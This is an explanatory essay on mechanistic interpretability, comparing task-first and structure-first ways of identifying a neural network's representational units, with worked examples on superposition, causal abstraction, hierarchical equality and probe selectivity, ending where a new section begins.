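# How to identify the representational units of a neural network: starting from its task or from its structure

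## What a representational unit is, and two ways to look for one

An artificial neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations that turns an input, such as the start of a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Training adjusts the network's weights, which can number in the billions, until the outputs are good. Because nobody writes the arithmetic by hand, the result is a system that works without an explanation of how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to provide one.

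A representational unit is a part of a network's activity or weights that carries one piece of information the network uses. For example, a language model that writes "the key is" but "the keys are" must represent whether the subject is singular or plural, and whatever part of the network does this is a candidate unit. Researchers disagree about how to find these units. Some first write down what the network might be computing and then search for the variables that computation needs. Others split the activity or weights by a general rule and then work out what the pieces represent. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) reported broad agreement that splitting a network into its basic units is still a central problem in the field.

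### Neurons, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called the activation. In pythia-1b, a small open model often used in this research, the list has 2,048 entries. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) calls each entry a neuron.

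It helps to picture the list as a point in a space with 2,048 axes, one per neuron. A direction is any line through that space, whether or not it runs along an axis. Reading off a position along a direction means taking a weighted sum of neurons:

d = α·a₁ + β·a₂ + … + b

The a's are neuron values. The weights α and β and the constant b are not part of the network, so the researcher has to find them, and most of the methodological problems start with that search. A neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the other weights and b are 0.

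Neurons were the natural first candidates for representational units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in 2015 and 2016 examined language networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, which no sensible label covers. Attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, have the same problem, and whole layers are too coarse to be very informative.

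The leading explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. (A feature, for the moment, is a property of the input, such as being written in French.) Superposition is possible because most features are absent most of the time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features, f₁ and f₂, are each either on (1) or off (0), and the layer has room for only one number, h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that treats a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second is wrong only when both features are on, because h is then 0 and both look absent. If each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other, this decoder recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% when p is one in a hundred. A linear decoder,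 which can only scale h and add a constant, recovers at most half.

Three features fit into two dimensions in much the same way if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength t, the readings along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. ReLU, a function common in neural networks, sets the negative readings to zero, leaving only the reading for the active feature. If all three features are equally active, they cancel, and the layer looks the same as when none are active.

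Neurons in such a layer take part in several features at once, which explains the odd mixtures. But polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. If two features lie on perpendicular directions, each 45 degrees from the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features, even though the features do not overlap and the layer has room for both. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much superposition and rotation each contribute in a real trained network. Under either explanation, the neuron axes are the wrong directions to examine, and others may be better.

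That hope rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in directions or linear subspaces of activation space. In symbols, the activation on an input x is roughly ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + …, where each w is a direction and each ρ gives how strongly the input has the corresponding property. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which some concepts are encoded this way, from a strong version, in which all are. The strong version is false for some models. Mueller and colleagues give the example of the days of the week, which language models can arrange in a circle that does not fit on a line. The weak version is well supported, including by many experiments in which pushing an activation along one direction changed the output as expected.

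Neurons can still be useful units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control how a model matches verbs to subjects. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, reduced the main route in pythia-1b to 18 neurons and one attention head, partly by selecting them by hand. Setting these parts to their average values removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb form. Copying in their values from a sentence with the opposite subject moved the preference 83% of the way to that sentence's. Inside the attention head, however, one learned direction in a 256-dimensional space had about as much effect as the whole head, so the convenient unit can change from neurons to a direction within a single circuit.

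### Vehicle and content

So far, "feature" has meant a property of the input, but in the literature it often means something inside the network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, linear directions and circuit nodes among the things called features. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, collects passages from two of the field's founding papers in which the word shifts back and forth between something inside the network and something in the input image.

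*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends a standard distinction from the philosophy of mind, between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. On a map, the blue line is the vehicle and the river is the content.

Grammatical number in language models is a clear example. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) examined six models, from the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, to a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion. He looked for directions along which activations vary and along which a change also shifts the model's preference for "are" and "were" over "is" and "was". In the late layers of every model, one direction was clearly distinct from the rest. He then reflected the activation along this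 direction, leaving everything else unchanged. On the prompt "The key next to the cabinets", the probability of "is" fell from 0.51 to 0.01 and that of "are" rose from 0.06 to 0.75.

The vehicle here is a direction in a late layer. The obvious reading is that its content is the grammatical number of the subject, but finding the vehicle does not settle the content. Schiffman found that flipping the direction during free writing also disrupted verbs he had not used to find it, producing phrases like "artificial intelligence have". This suggests that the direction represents grammatical number in general, not just a preference for the word "are". It doesn't quite show whether the content is the number of the subject or of the upcoming verb, because the two match in correct English.

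A network might represent grammatical number as binary, with one mark for singular and an opposite mark for plural, or as what linguists call privative, with a mark for plural and none for singular. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found an asymmetry in Pythia-70M, a smaller relative of pythia-1b, that suggests a privative representation. The neurons that Yao and colleagues found at the subject in pythia-1b are consistent with this. They are highly active on plural nouns, but about as active on singular nouns as on words that are not nouns. Someone could therefore know exactly which neurons to change and still be wrong about what they represent, by describing a plural detector as a singular-or-plural switch.

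### Three senses of "task"

The word "task" is as ambiguous as "feature". Writers use it in at least three senses, and the dispute over whether to start from a network's task or its structure depends on which one they mean.

A network's task can mean three things. The first is the training objective, such as predicting the next token, which covers everything the network was rewarded for. The second is a single behaviour that a researcher picks out, such as making verbs agree with their subjects. The third is an algorithm that the researcher supposes the network runs to produce that behaviour. For agreement, Yao and colleagues give a minimal algorithm: recognise and store the subject's number, carry it to the verb's position, and license the matching verb form there.

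The paper's own training results show that identifying a behaviour isn't enough to predict which parts of a network produce it. By step 2,000 of 143,000, pythia-1b got 99% of the test pairs right, and it stayed good at the task to the end. Early on, two attention heads in the last layer carried the number forward, but by step 18,000 a head two layers earlier had become the most important one. The vehicles had moved even though the behaviour hardly changed, and the three-step outline fits the finished model as well as any.

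Whether units can be found before the task is fixed depends on what "task" means. If it means the training objective, the task is fixed before the trained network exists, and the only open question is whether the search for units has to use it. Many methods don't. If it means a chosen behaviour, methods differ. Some run on general text without reference to agreement or any other behaviour, and their users hope that the units will be useful for whatever behaviour comes up later. Others need a behaviour to be chosen first. Schiffman's method is one of these, because it relies on sensitivity to a score.

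The answer can differ again when "task" means a hypothesised algorithm, because Schiffman's method doesn't need one in advance. He also trained small networks on addition modulo 53, which works like a clock face with 53 hours, and fitted a linear map to the change in the extracted activations when 1 is added. The map turned out to be a set of rotations, which nobody had specified beforehand. Earlier researchers had reached a similar finding by guessing the mechanism and designing probes for it. Schiffman's units therefore come after the task in the second sense and before it in the third. Two people who disagree about whether the task comes first can both be right about the same experiment if they mean different things by "task".

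### Two orders of search

A task-first method starts with a hypothesis about the computation and looks for its variables in the network. For subject-verb agreement, it might look for a part of the activation that holds the subject's number. Replacing that part's value with the value from another sentence should change the verb as the hypothesized algorithm predicts. The theory of causal abstraction makes this condition exact. A structure-first method decomposes activations or weights by a general criterion and interprets the parts afterwards. The criterion is often sparsity, meaning that only a few parts should be active on any one input. The best-known tool of this kind is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary.

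Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, offer about as pure a structure-first definition as one could ask for. They want a set of directions such that every activation is a sum of at most K of them, and such that no two overlap too much. The largest overlap, μ, has to satisfy

μ < 1/(2K − 1)

With K = 50, the limit is about 0.01. Below the limit, no activation has two different descriptions of the permitted size. The definition doesn't refer to behaviour or to an algorithm. Neurons fit the definition poorly. Their values make up the activation, so they reconstruct it perfectly, but they are hard to tell apart when overlap is measured with a metric derived from the activations, because even perpendicular axes can overlap under that metric.

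The closest published terms to task-first and structure-first come from *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025). "What-then-where" starts with a candidate algorithm and searches the network for places that could implement it. "Where-then-what" starts by finding a circuit, a subset of the network that reproduces the behaviour, and then interprets its components. In the paper's experiments on tiny networks, each strategy turned up many rival explanations. What-then-where is task-first in the sense used here. Where-then-what matches structure-first only in part, because it still explains a behaviour that the researcher has already chosen. Fitting a dictionary to activations on all kinds of text doesn't require choosing a behaviour first.

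Sharkey and colleagues divide the methods slightly differently. Their first category, reverse engineering, decomposes the network and then works out what the components do, without fixing a behaviour at the outset. This is the structure-first approach without the qualification. Their other category, concept-based interpretability, starts with concepts the network might use and looks for components that match them. It is looser than the task-first approach because a list of concepts does not specify an algorithm.

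### How strong a claim about a unit is

Both camps report that they have "found" features, and the word covers claims of very different strength. Shi and colleagues distinguish six.

| Claim | What it requires | In the case of grammatical number |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | Some decoder does better with the activation than without it | A classifier guesses singular or plural better than a fixed guess would |
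| Accessible | A decoder of a stated kind reads the value to within a stated error | A weighted sum of neurons gives the number almost perfectly |
| Identified | The method recovers the direction itself, up to order, sign and scale | The direction the method returns is the one the network writes number along |
| Substitutable | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation | Verbs still agree after the replacement |
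| Causally used | Intervening on the feature moves behaviour through the claimed pathway | Flipping the direction turns "is" into "are" |
| Faithful to the mechanism | The account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to | It correctly forecasts what happens in new sentences when a researcher alters other parts of the circuit |

The claims grow more demanding down the table, but Shi and colleagues warn against assuming that each implies the one before. A value can be readable even when many different sets of directions would account for the data equally well. A reconstruction can preserve the model's behaviour while producing it by a different computation.

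Much early work showed only that information was present in a network. Between 2016 and 2019, as Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained classifiers on activations and catalogued the information in them, from syntactic categories to sentence length. But a network may carry information it never uses. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) provides stronger evidence by altering a linear encoding of subject number in BERT, an older language model. BERT had conjugated 91% of verbs correctly, but after the change it got up to 85% of them wrong. This suggests that it was following the altered number, because it would have been guessing if it had merely lost the information.

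Schiffman's direction also passes that test, and it is arguably substitutable, at least for agreement. When he kept only that direction and discarded the rest of the activation, each model still ranked a plural prompt above a singular one at least 91% of the time. This result doesn't establish that the direction is identified, because other interventions might also work.

A task-first search usually starts with an intervention, so its first result is already evidence about whether the network causally uses a variable, but it can only test variables that someone thought to name. A structure-first search starts with reconstruction and may return thousands of candidates that nobody named. Researchers must still test whether the network uses each one.

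## The case for fixing the task first

People who favour the task-first approach tend to think that researchers have to name the variables first. In their view, a state represents something only through its role in a computation: certain inputs put the system into that state, and later steps use it to produce an output. Without the computation, a researcher has only numbers that could be grouped in endlessly many ways. On this view, the computation determines what the units are, so anyone who looks for units before naming a computation has not yet said what would count as finding one.

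Philosophers and vision scientists worked out most of this argument for brains, long before anyone applied it to language models.

### What a system computes, and why

David Marr, a vision scientist, thought the neuroscientists of his day focused too much on the properties of individual cells. In *Vision* (1982), he separated three levels of explanation. The computational level covers what a system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

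Shagrir and Bechtel argue in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* that most readers of Marr have neglected the "why". One of their examples is stereo vision. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two eyes, and the brain uses this difference, the disparity, to judge depth. It first has to match the spots in the left image with those in the right. Four spots in each image allow 16 possible pairs, of which only 4 are correct. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio proposed that the brain computes a pairing in which each spot has at most one partner and disparity changes smoothly almost everywhere.

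That is the "what", and the "why" depends on the physical world. Each spot has one partner because a point on a surface can only be in one place at a time, and disparity changes smoothly because most objects have fairly smooth surfaces. A brain that computed exactly the same function in a world of spiky objects would not be matching anything.

On this reading, Marr thought it was practically impossible to work out the function by studying cells and abstracting from them, and better to start with the features of the world that the function has to respect. This is good advice about where to get hypotheses, but it doesn't show that the units themselves depend on the task. A patient enough researcher might still find them by starting from the cells.

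### One device, two computations

Shagrir, in *Content, Computation and Externalism*, gives an argument for fixing the task first that further study of the structure can't answer. He describes an electronic device with two gates that receive the same two input voltages. A voltage is low if it is under 2.5 volts, middle if between 2.5 and 5, and high if above 5. The gates behave as follows.

| Inputs | First gate emits | Second gate emits |
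|---|---|---|
| Both low | Low | Low |
| At least one middle, none high | Middle | Middle |
| Exactly one high | Middle | High |
| Both high | High | Middle |

Suppose an engineer counts high voltages as 1 and everything else as 0. The first gate then outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the second outputs 1 only when exactly one input is. The two outputs, read together as a two-digit binary number, are the sum of the inputs, so the device is an adding machine. For example, 1 + 1 produces the digits 1 and 0, which is binary for 2.

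If the engineer also counts middle voltages as 1, both gates output 1 whenever at least one input is 1. The device is then a pair of identical OR gates and cannot add. The hardware is the same, and both descriptions are true of it.

According to Shagrir, the task decides which description gives a device's computational identity. Two devices used for addition are computationally equivalent for that purpose, even if only one of them would also work as a pair of OR gates. He argues that cognitive science has to classify systems this way. Two people's visual systems probably differ in small physical ways, so each may implement some structures that the other does not. If all of these structures counted toward computational identity, no theory of vision could cover both people.

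Because the physical facts support several structures, researchers need something else to choose between them. Shagrir argues that they need content, meaning what the states stand for, although only its formal side matters. If a neuron fires weakly for one class of objects and strongly for another, a researcher can use the boundary between the classes to decide where to put the threshold, whether the classes are green and red things or round and rectangular ones.

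One could object that the device computes a single three-valued function, from which both descriptions follow. Shagrir replies that the two structures could instead depend on different physical properties of the gates, such as their voltages and temperatures, in which case there may be no deeper function. He also denies that his view makes computation a matter of opinion. Researchers can choose whether to study how a visual system extracts depth, but their choice doesn't determine whether it does so or which of its structures it uses to do so.

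The philosopher Frances Egan disagrees about content. She and Shagrir debate a simpler case from his *On Egan's Conception of Computation*. A gate emits a high voltage if either input is high. It is an OR gate if high means 1, but an AND gate if low means 1. Depending on how the gate is connected to pressure sensors and a robot arm, it moves the arm either when at least one sensor detects contact or only when both do. Shagrir thinks that what the voltages represent makes OR the right explanation in the first case and AND in the second. Egan replies, in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, that content adds nothing to the explanation once someone has specified how the gate behaves at each voltage and how the sensors affect those voltages, which are causal facts.

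The disagreement matters more for a whole network than for a single component. Someone who examined only the gate could not tell which explanation applies, so both philosophers have to look at its surroundings. For a whole network, if Egan is right, a full causal description would settle what each part computes, and researchers can get such a description because they can inspect every weight and record every activation. That would give some support to the structure-first approach.

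### Representing something for a task

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned this tradition into tests for language models. In Harding's setup, a task D is a finite set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. A network S processes an input s and produces an activation h(s) at some layer, which the later layers turn into an output. The vehicle is h(D), the whole pattern of activations across the task's inputs. It represents a property Z, such as a word's part of speech, if it meets three criteria:

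- **Information.** The pattern h(D) carries information about Z.
- **Use.** The network uses that information to perform D.
- **Misrepresentation.** It is possible, at least in principle, for h(s) to get Z wrong on some input in D.

Harding imagines a version of BERT trained to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, which wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher might suggest that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some activations carry information about the word's part of speech, the classification depends on those activations, and the information they carry can be wrong. Without the third condition, representations could help explain only the network's correct classifications.

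Harding proposes testing for information with a probe, a classifier trained to read Z from the activations. The other two tests use the probe to intervene on the activations. One removes the information about Z, which should make the network worse at the task if it uses that information. The other corrects the information on an input where it is wrong, which should improve the output.

All three criteria refer to the task. Changing D changes the inputs over which the vehicle is defined, and can change whether the network uses the information. A model might use a noun's grammatical number to choose a verb form but ignore it when judging whether the same sentence is cheerful. On Harding's criteria, the same activations would represent number for the first task but only carry information about it for the second. "Task" here means a chosen behaviour, which the model need not have been trained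 for.

Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation. They help to judge a proposed vehicle, but they don't specify how the vehicles in a network combine into an algorithm.

### When a network implements an algorithm

The theory of causal abstraction fills that gap. It treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. Computer programs, logic circuits and neural networks all fit this description. Intervening on a model means overriding one or more of its rules, for example by holding a variable at 1, and then running the model as usual.

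Let L be the network and H the algorithm. Comparing them takes two maps. The map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The two models match if

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In other words, a researcher can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and run the algorithm, and get the same answer either way. The requirement is much stricter than matching outputs on ordinary inputs, because the algorithm also has to predict what happens when someone interferes with the network halfway through.

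*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses this condition to define what it takes to implement a computation. In the simplest case, constructive abstraction, each variable in the algorithm has its own group of network variables and a function that turns the group's values into the variable's value. The groups don't overlap, and any network variables outside them are ignored. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if the matching condition holds under this grouping.

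Groups of neurons are often too crude, for the same reasons that led researchers to move from neurons to directions. The definition therefore first allows a translation, which redescribes the network in new variables through a one-to-one map and so loses no information. Rotating the axes of activation space is one example. An algorithm is an abstraction under translation of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of some translated version of that network.

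This leads to Geiger and colleagues' "no computation without abstraction" principle: a system implements a computation only if the computation is an abstraction under translation of the system. The name plays on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation". The principle states only a necessary condition, although Geiger and colleagues lean towards treating it as sufficient too. In a 2026 revision, they replaced it with a definition of implementation relative to a class of permitted translations. Under this definition, anyone who claims that a network implements an algorithm has to say which translations they allow.

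### A worked example

The recurring example in this work is a test called hierarchical equality. Someone sees two pairs of objects. The objects within each pair are either the same or different, and the person has to say whether that relation is the same for both pairs. The correct answer is yes for two diamonds followed by two smiling faces, and also for two different shapes followed by two different faces. It is no for two diamonds followed by a smile and a frown. Humans and chimpanzees can learn the task, but other primates and pigeons have not succeeded.

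If each object is a 0 or a 1, an obvious algorithm uses two intermediate variables. Call it M:

- B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, and otherwise 0.
- B₂ is 1 if A₃ = A₄, and otherwise 0.
- The answer C is 1 (yes) if B₁ = B₂, and otherwise 0 (no).

Geiger and colleagues also built a small network by hand that performs the task. It has four inputs, two hidden rows of four neurons each, and one output. Its weights give the following rules, where ReLU again turns negative numbers into zero.

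First hidden row:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

Second hidden row:

k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), k₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂), k₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)

Output:

Y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

The network answers yes if Y is 0 and no if Y is positive. The two weights of −0.99 have to be negative. With +0.99, the output would be 1.98 when both pairs differ, and the network would wrongly answer no.

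We can align the network with M by assigning h₁ and h₂ to B₁, and h₃ and h₄ to B₂. Each B is 1 if its two neurons have equal values. The second hidden row corresponds to nothing in M.

In the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the first pair matches and the second doesn't. The first hidden row is (0, 0, 1, 0). Its first two neurons are equal, so B₁ = 1, and its last two differ, so B₂ = 0. The second hidden row is (0, 1, 0, 1), which gives Y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, the correct answer (no).

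The next step is an interchange intervention, which replaces part of the activation on one input with its value on another. On the input (1, 1, 0, 0), the second pair matches, and h₃ and h₄ are both 0. Copying these values into the first run changes the first hidden row to (0, 0, 0, 0), so Y becomes 0 and the answer becomes yes. M predicts this, because setting B₂ to 1 makes it equal to B₁.

The same swap should have the opposite effect when the first pair differs, and it does.

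| Run | First hidden row | Second hidden row | Y | Network's answer | M's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | No | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0: no |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) after the swap | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Yes | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 1: yes |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | Yes | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0: yes |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) after the swap | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | No | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1: no |

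Neurons h₃ and h₄ behave like a record of whether the second pair matches. If they simply pushed the network towards yes or no, the swap would push it the same way both times, which it doesn't.

The theory covers only values that some input produces, because M and the network can disagree on other values. For example, no input can make h₁ and h₂ both equal to 1, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive. If someone forces them to 1 while the second pair matches, B₁ and B₂ both count as 1 and M predicts yes, but Y comes to 0.02 and the network outputs no. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) checked a larger handmade network within this limit. It handles three shapes, so there are 81 possible inputs, 6,561 swaps from one other input and 531,441 from two. The algorithm predicted the result every time.

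The example also meets Harding's criteria. The last two neurons of the first hidden row carry information about whether the second pair matches, and the network uses that information. After the first swap, these neurons misrepresent the pair by indicating a match that isn't there, which makes the network's answer wrong.

Mistakes that happen without any intervention are harder to interpret. Suppose a network gets one input wrong. An algorithm with the same mistake built in would describe the network more accurately than M does, and under that algorithm the network has not misrepresented anything. To call the mistake a misrepresentation, a researcher has to prefer M despite its lower accuracy. In their revised text, Geiger and colleagues suggest that a researcher might prefer M if it is simpler, or if the wider system treats the response as an error and tends to correct it.

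Trained networks are not as neatly organized as handmade ones. When researchers trained a network on hierarchical equality, they could not find the causal model M by assigning groups of neurons to its variables. They found it after rotating the axes of one hidden layer, using a method called distributed alignment search to learn the rotation.

### A rival circuit with the same answers

If a translation can reveal an algorithm, it can also make one circuit look like another. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a rival circuit, M*, which takes the same four inputs as M and always gives the same answer. Its intermediate variables are different:

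- D₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, exactly like B₁.
- D₂ is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs.
- C copies D₂.

M* has no variable for whether the second pair matches. It has one for the first pair, D₁, but D₁ does not affect C, which depends only on D₂.

| First pair | Second pair | B₁ | B₂ | D₁ | D₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same | Different | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
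| Different | Same | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Different | Different | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A simple rule translates M* into M. In every row of the table, B₁ equals D₁, and B₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. The rule also works in reverse, since D₂ is 1 exactly when B₁ and B₂ are equal, so the translation loses no information.

Interventions on M can also be translated into M*, but they become more complicated. Setting B₂ to 1 means replacing the rule for D₂ with "copy D₁". Setting B₁ to 0 means setting D₁ to 0 and rewriting the rule for D₂ so that D₂ is 1 when A₃ and A₄ differ. The answer is then yes exactly when the second pair differs, as in M when B₁ is held at 0. In the neural network, a researcher only had to copy two numbers.

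So M is an abstraction under translation of M*, and it is unclear what the units of M* are. In the circuit's own variables, the comparison of the first pair has no effect and the comparison of the second pair is missing, but in the translated variables both comparisons drive the answer. If the translated variables are the units, their vehicles are strange. The philosopher Nicholas Shea has suggested that vehicles could be sets of points in activation space, but even that is too concrete here, because the only thing that corresponds to "the first pair matches" is an operation on the circuit.

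Geiger and colleagues point out that the translation passes the usual test of a causal explanation, because it correctly predicts what would happen under various changes and shows how to control the system. They understand why many people would say that M* doesn't implement M, but this test doesn't support that intuition.

A structure-first researcher can reply that M* already has variables, D₁ and D₂, and that we should use those. Setting D₁ by hand never changes the answer in M*, whereas changing B₁ in M always does, so ordinary interventions can distinguish the circuits. This reply is good for a circuit drawn with labelled wires but weaker for a trained network, whose ready-made variables are its neurons. If neurons are often the wrong units, researchers have to allow some translations, and they need a reason to allow rotations but not the rule that turns M* into M. The wiring doesn't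 provide that reason, and although sparsity might, it is a criterion the researcher has added to the structure.

The example is also a problem for the task-first side. M and M* both perform hierarchical equality perfectly, so choosing it as the behaviour to explain does not settle the choice between B₂ and D₂. That requires a hypothesised algorithm. But without limits on the translations, a matching algorithm is too easy to find, since a 2025 theorem shows that any algorithm for a task can be matched to almost any network that performs it.

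### When the task is vague or unknown

A more practical objection is that nobody can write down most of what a language model does. Researchers see a small sample of its behaviour, and task names such as "summarising a text" or "detecting toxic comments" cover many cases that no benchmark includes. If units depend on the task and the task is vague, the units seem to be vague too.

Tasks can also change during an investigation, and Shagrir and Bechtel criticise Marr for not taking this seriously enough. Their example is George Beadle and Edward Tatum, whose field had set out to explain how genes produce an organism's visible traits. By 1941, they had recast genes as producers of enzymes. Beadle and Tatum had to study the mechanism to find out what it was for, which is roughly the order the structure-first camp recommends.

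Geiger and colleagues accept that tasks are often vague, and they judge an explanation by how well it predicts new cases. Suppose a child passes the hierarchical equality test with shapes and faces, and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If the child has learned M as a general method, a version with shapes and arrows should be easy. If the child fails this version, the original test did not measure the intended ability, and the child's internal state represents sameness only within some narrower range. The researcher must then revise both the task and the content of the unit. A vague task is therefore a reason to test the hypothesis on more kinds of input, but researchers can start without a complete definition.

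Some evidence suggests that this works for language models. Geiger and colleagues cite 2025 work by Jing Huang and others on variants of familiar tasks. For example, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two numbers might be given the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Locating the variables of a hypothesised algorithm, using only linear translations, helped to predict how models would behave on variants that could defeat other prediction methods. Roughly speaking, the models succeeded when they matched the new input to an algorithm they already had. This is encouraging for the task-first view, but it doesn't show that units found in some other way would predict less well.

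Prediction might also distinguish M from M*, but the arrows example alone doesn't. If the child treats up and down as new values of A₃ and A₄, both circuits give the right answers. They differ if the child compares the arrows in some new way. In M, the result can go straight into B₂, and the rest of the algorithm works as before. M* has no variable for that result, so the child would have to relearn the rule for D₂. Geiger and colleagues argue more generally that an algorithm predicts new cases poorly if its variables don't match the way the system works.

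That answer gives structure a larger role than the opening argument did. To know which variables are native to a network, a researcher has to know something about how it works and learns. Geiger and colleagues say this too, and suggest it as a possible reason for preferring linear maps. They add that the right restrictions may differ between brains and artificial networks.

One argument for starting with an algorithm is that people tend to propose short, general ones, and there is evidence that both humans and neural networks favour compact solutions when they learn. A researcher's guess therefore has a reasonable chance of resembling what training produced, at least for tasks that have a compact solution.

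## How a hypothesis about the task is tested against activations

Researchers have to check even a plausible hypothesised algorithm against the network. The simplest check is to try to read one of the algorithm's variables from the activations. A stronger one is to predict how the activations should be arranged and then look for that arrangement. The strongest is to change the variable inside the network and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

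### Reading a variable with a probe

To build a probe for parts of speech, a researcher runs a language model on text that linguists have labelled and records the activations for each word. The researcher then trains a classifier to predict the labels from the activations and scores it on new sentences. A linear probe only takes weighted sums of the activations. Other probes are small neural networks.

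A probe's high score doesn't by itself show that the network has learned the property being probed for. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, John Hewitt compares a network's activations to a camera's photos. We don't say that a camera has learned to recognise objects just because someone can train a network to label its photos. Similarly, if an activation preserves the whole sentence, a flexible enough probe can extract anything that can be worked out from it.

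Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, suggested measuring how much of the work the probe does. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb. No language model could have learned these labels in advance, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. The probe's selectivity is the difference between its two scores:

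selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

They tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on the real labels. But the large probe could memorise almost any labelling, so its score of 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo.

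Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. Linear probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer is closer to the input, so its higher accuracy may come from making individual words easier to recognise. Hewitt says this only reopens the question of which layer represents parts of speech better.

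Researchers still use control tasks, but they have to adapt them to the shortcuts a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

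*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind control tasks that a probe's accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. It also depends on the activations, because random labels are easier to learn from activations that make words easy to recognise. Low selectivity, meaning a small gap between accuracy on real and random labels, can therefore reflect the network as well as the probe. The paper's probe got 74% on random part-of-speech labels, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way.

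Even a perfectly selective probe meets only Harding's information criterion, because later layers may not use what the probe reads. If a linear probe does no better on a trained network than on an untrained one, this is evidence against a linear encoding at that layer, but the variable could still be in another layer or in a form the probe can't read.

### Predicting the geometry of beliefs

When researchers know the process that generated the training data, they can predict more than whether a variable is readable from the activations. They can calculate what an ideal predictor would believe after each token, then check whether the activations are arranged like those beliefs. The task here is the training objective, so researchers don't have to choose a particular behaviour to study.

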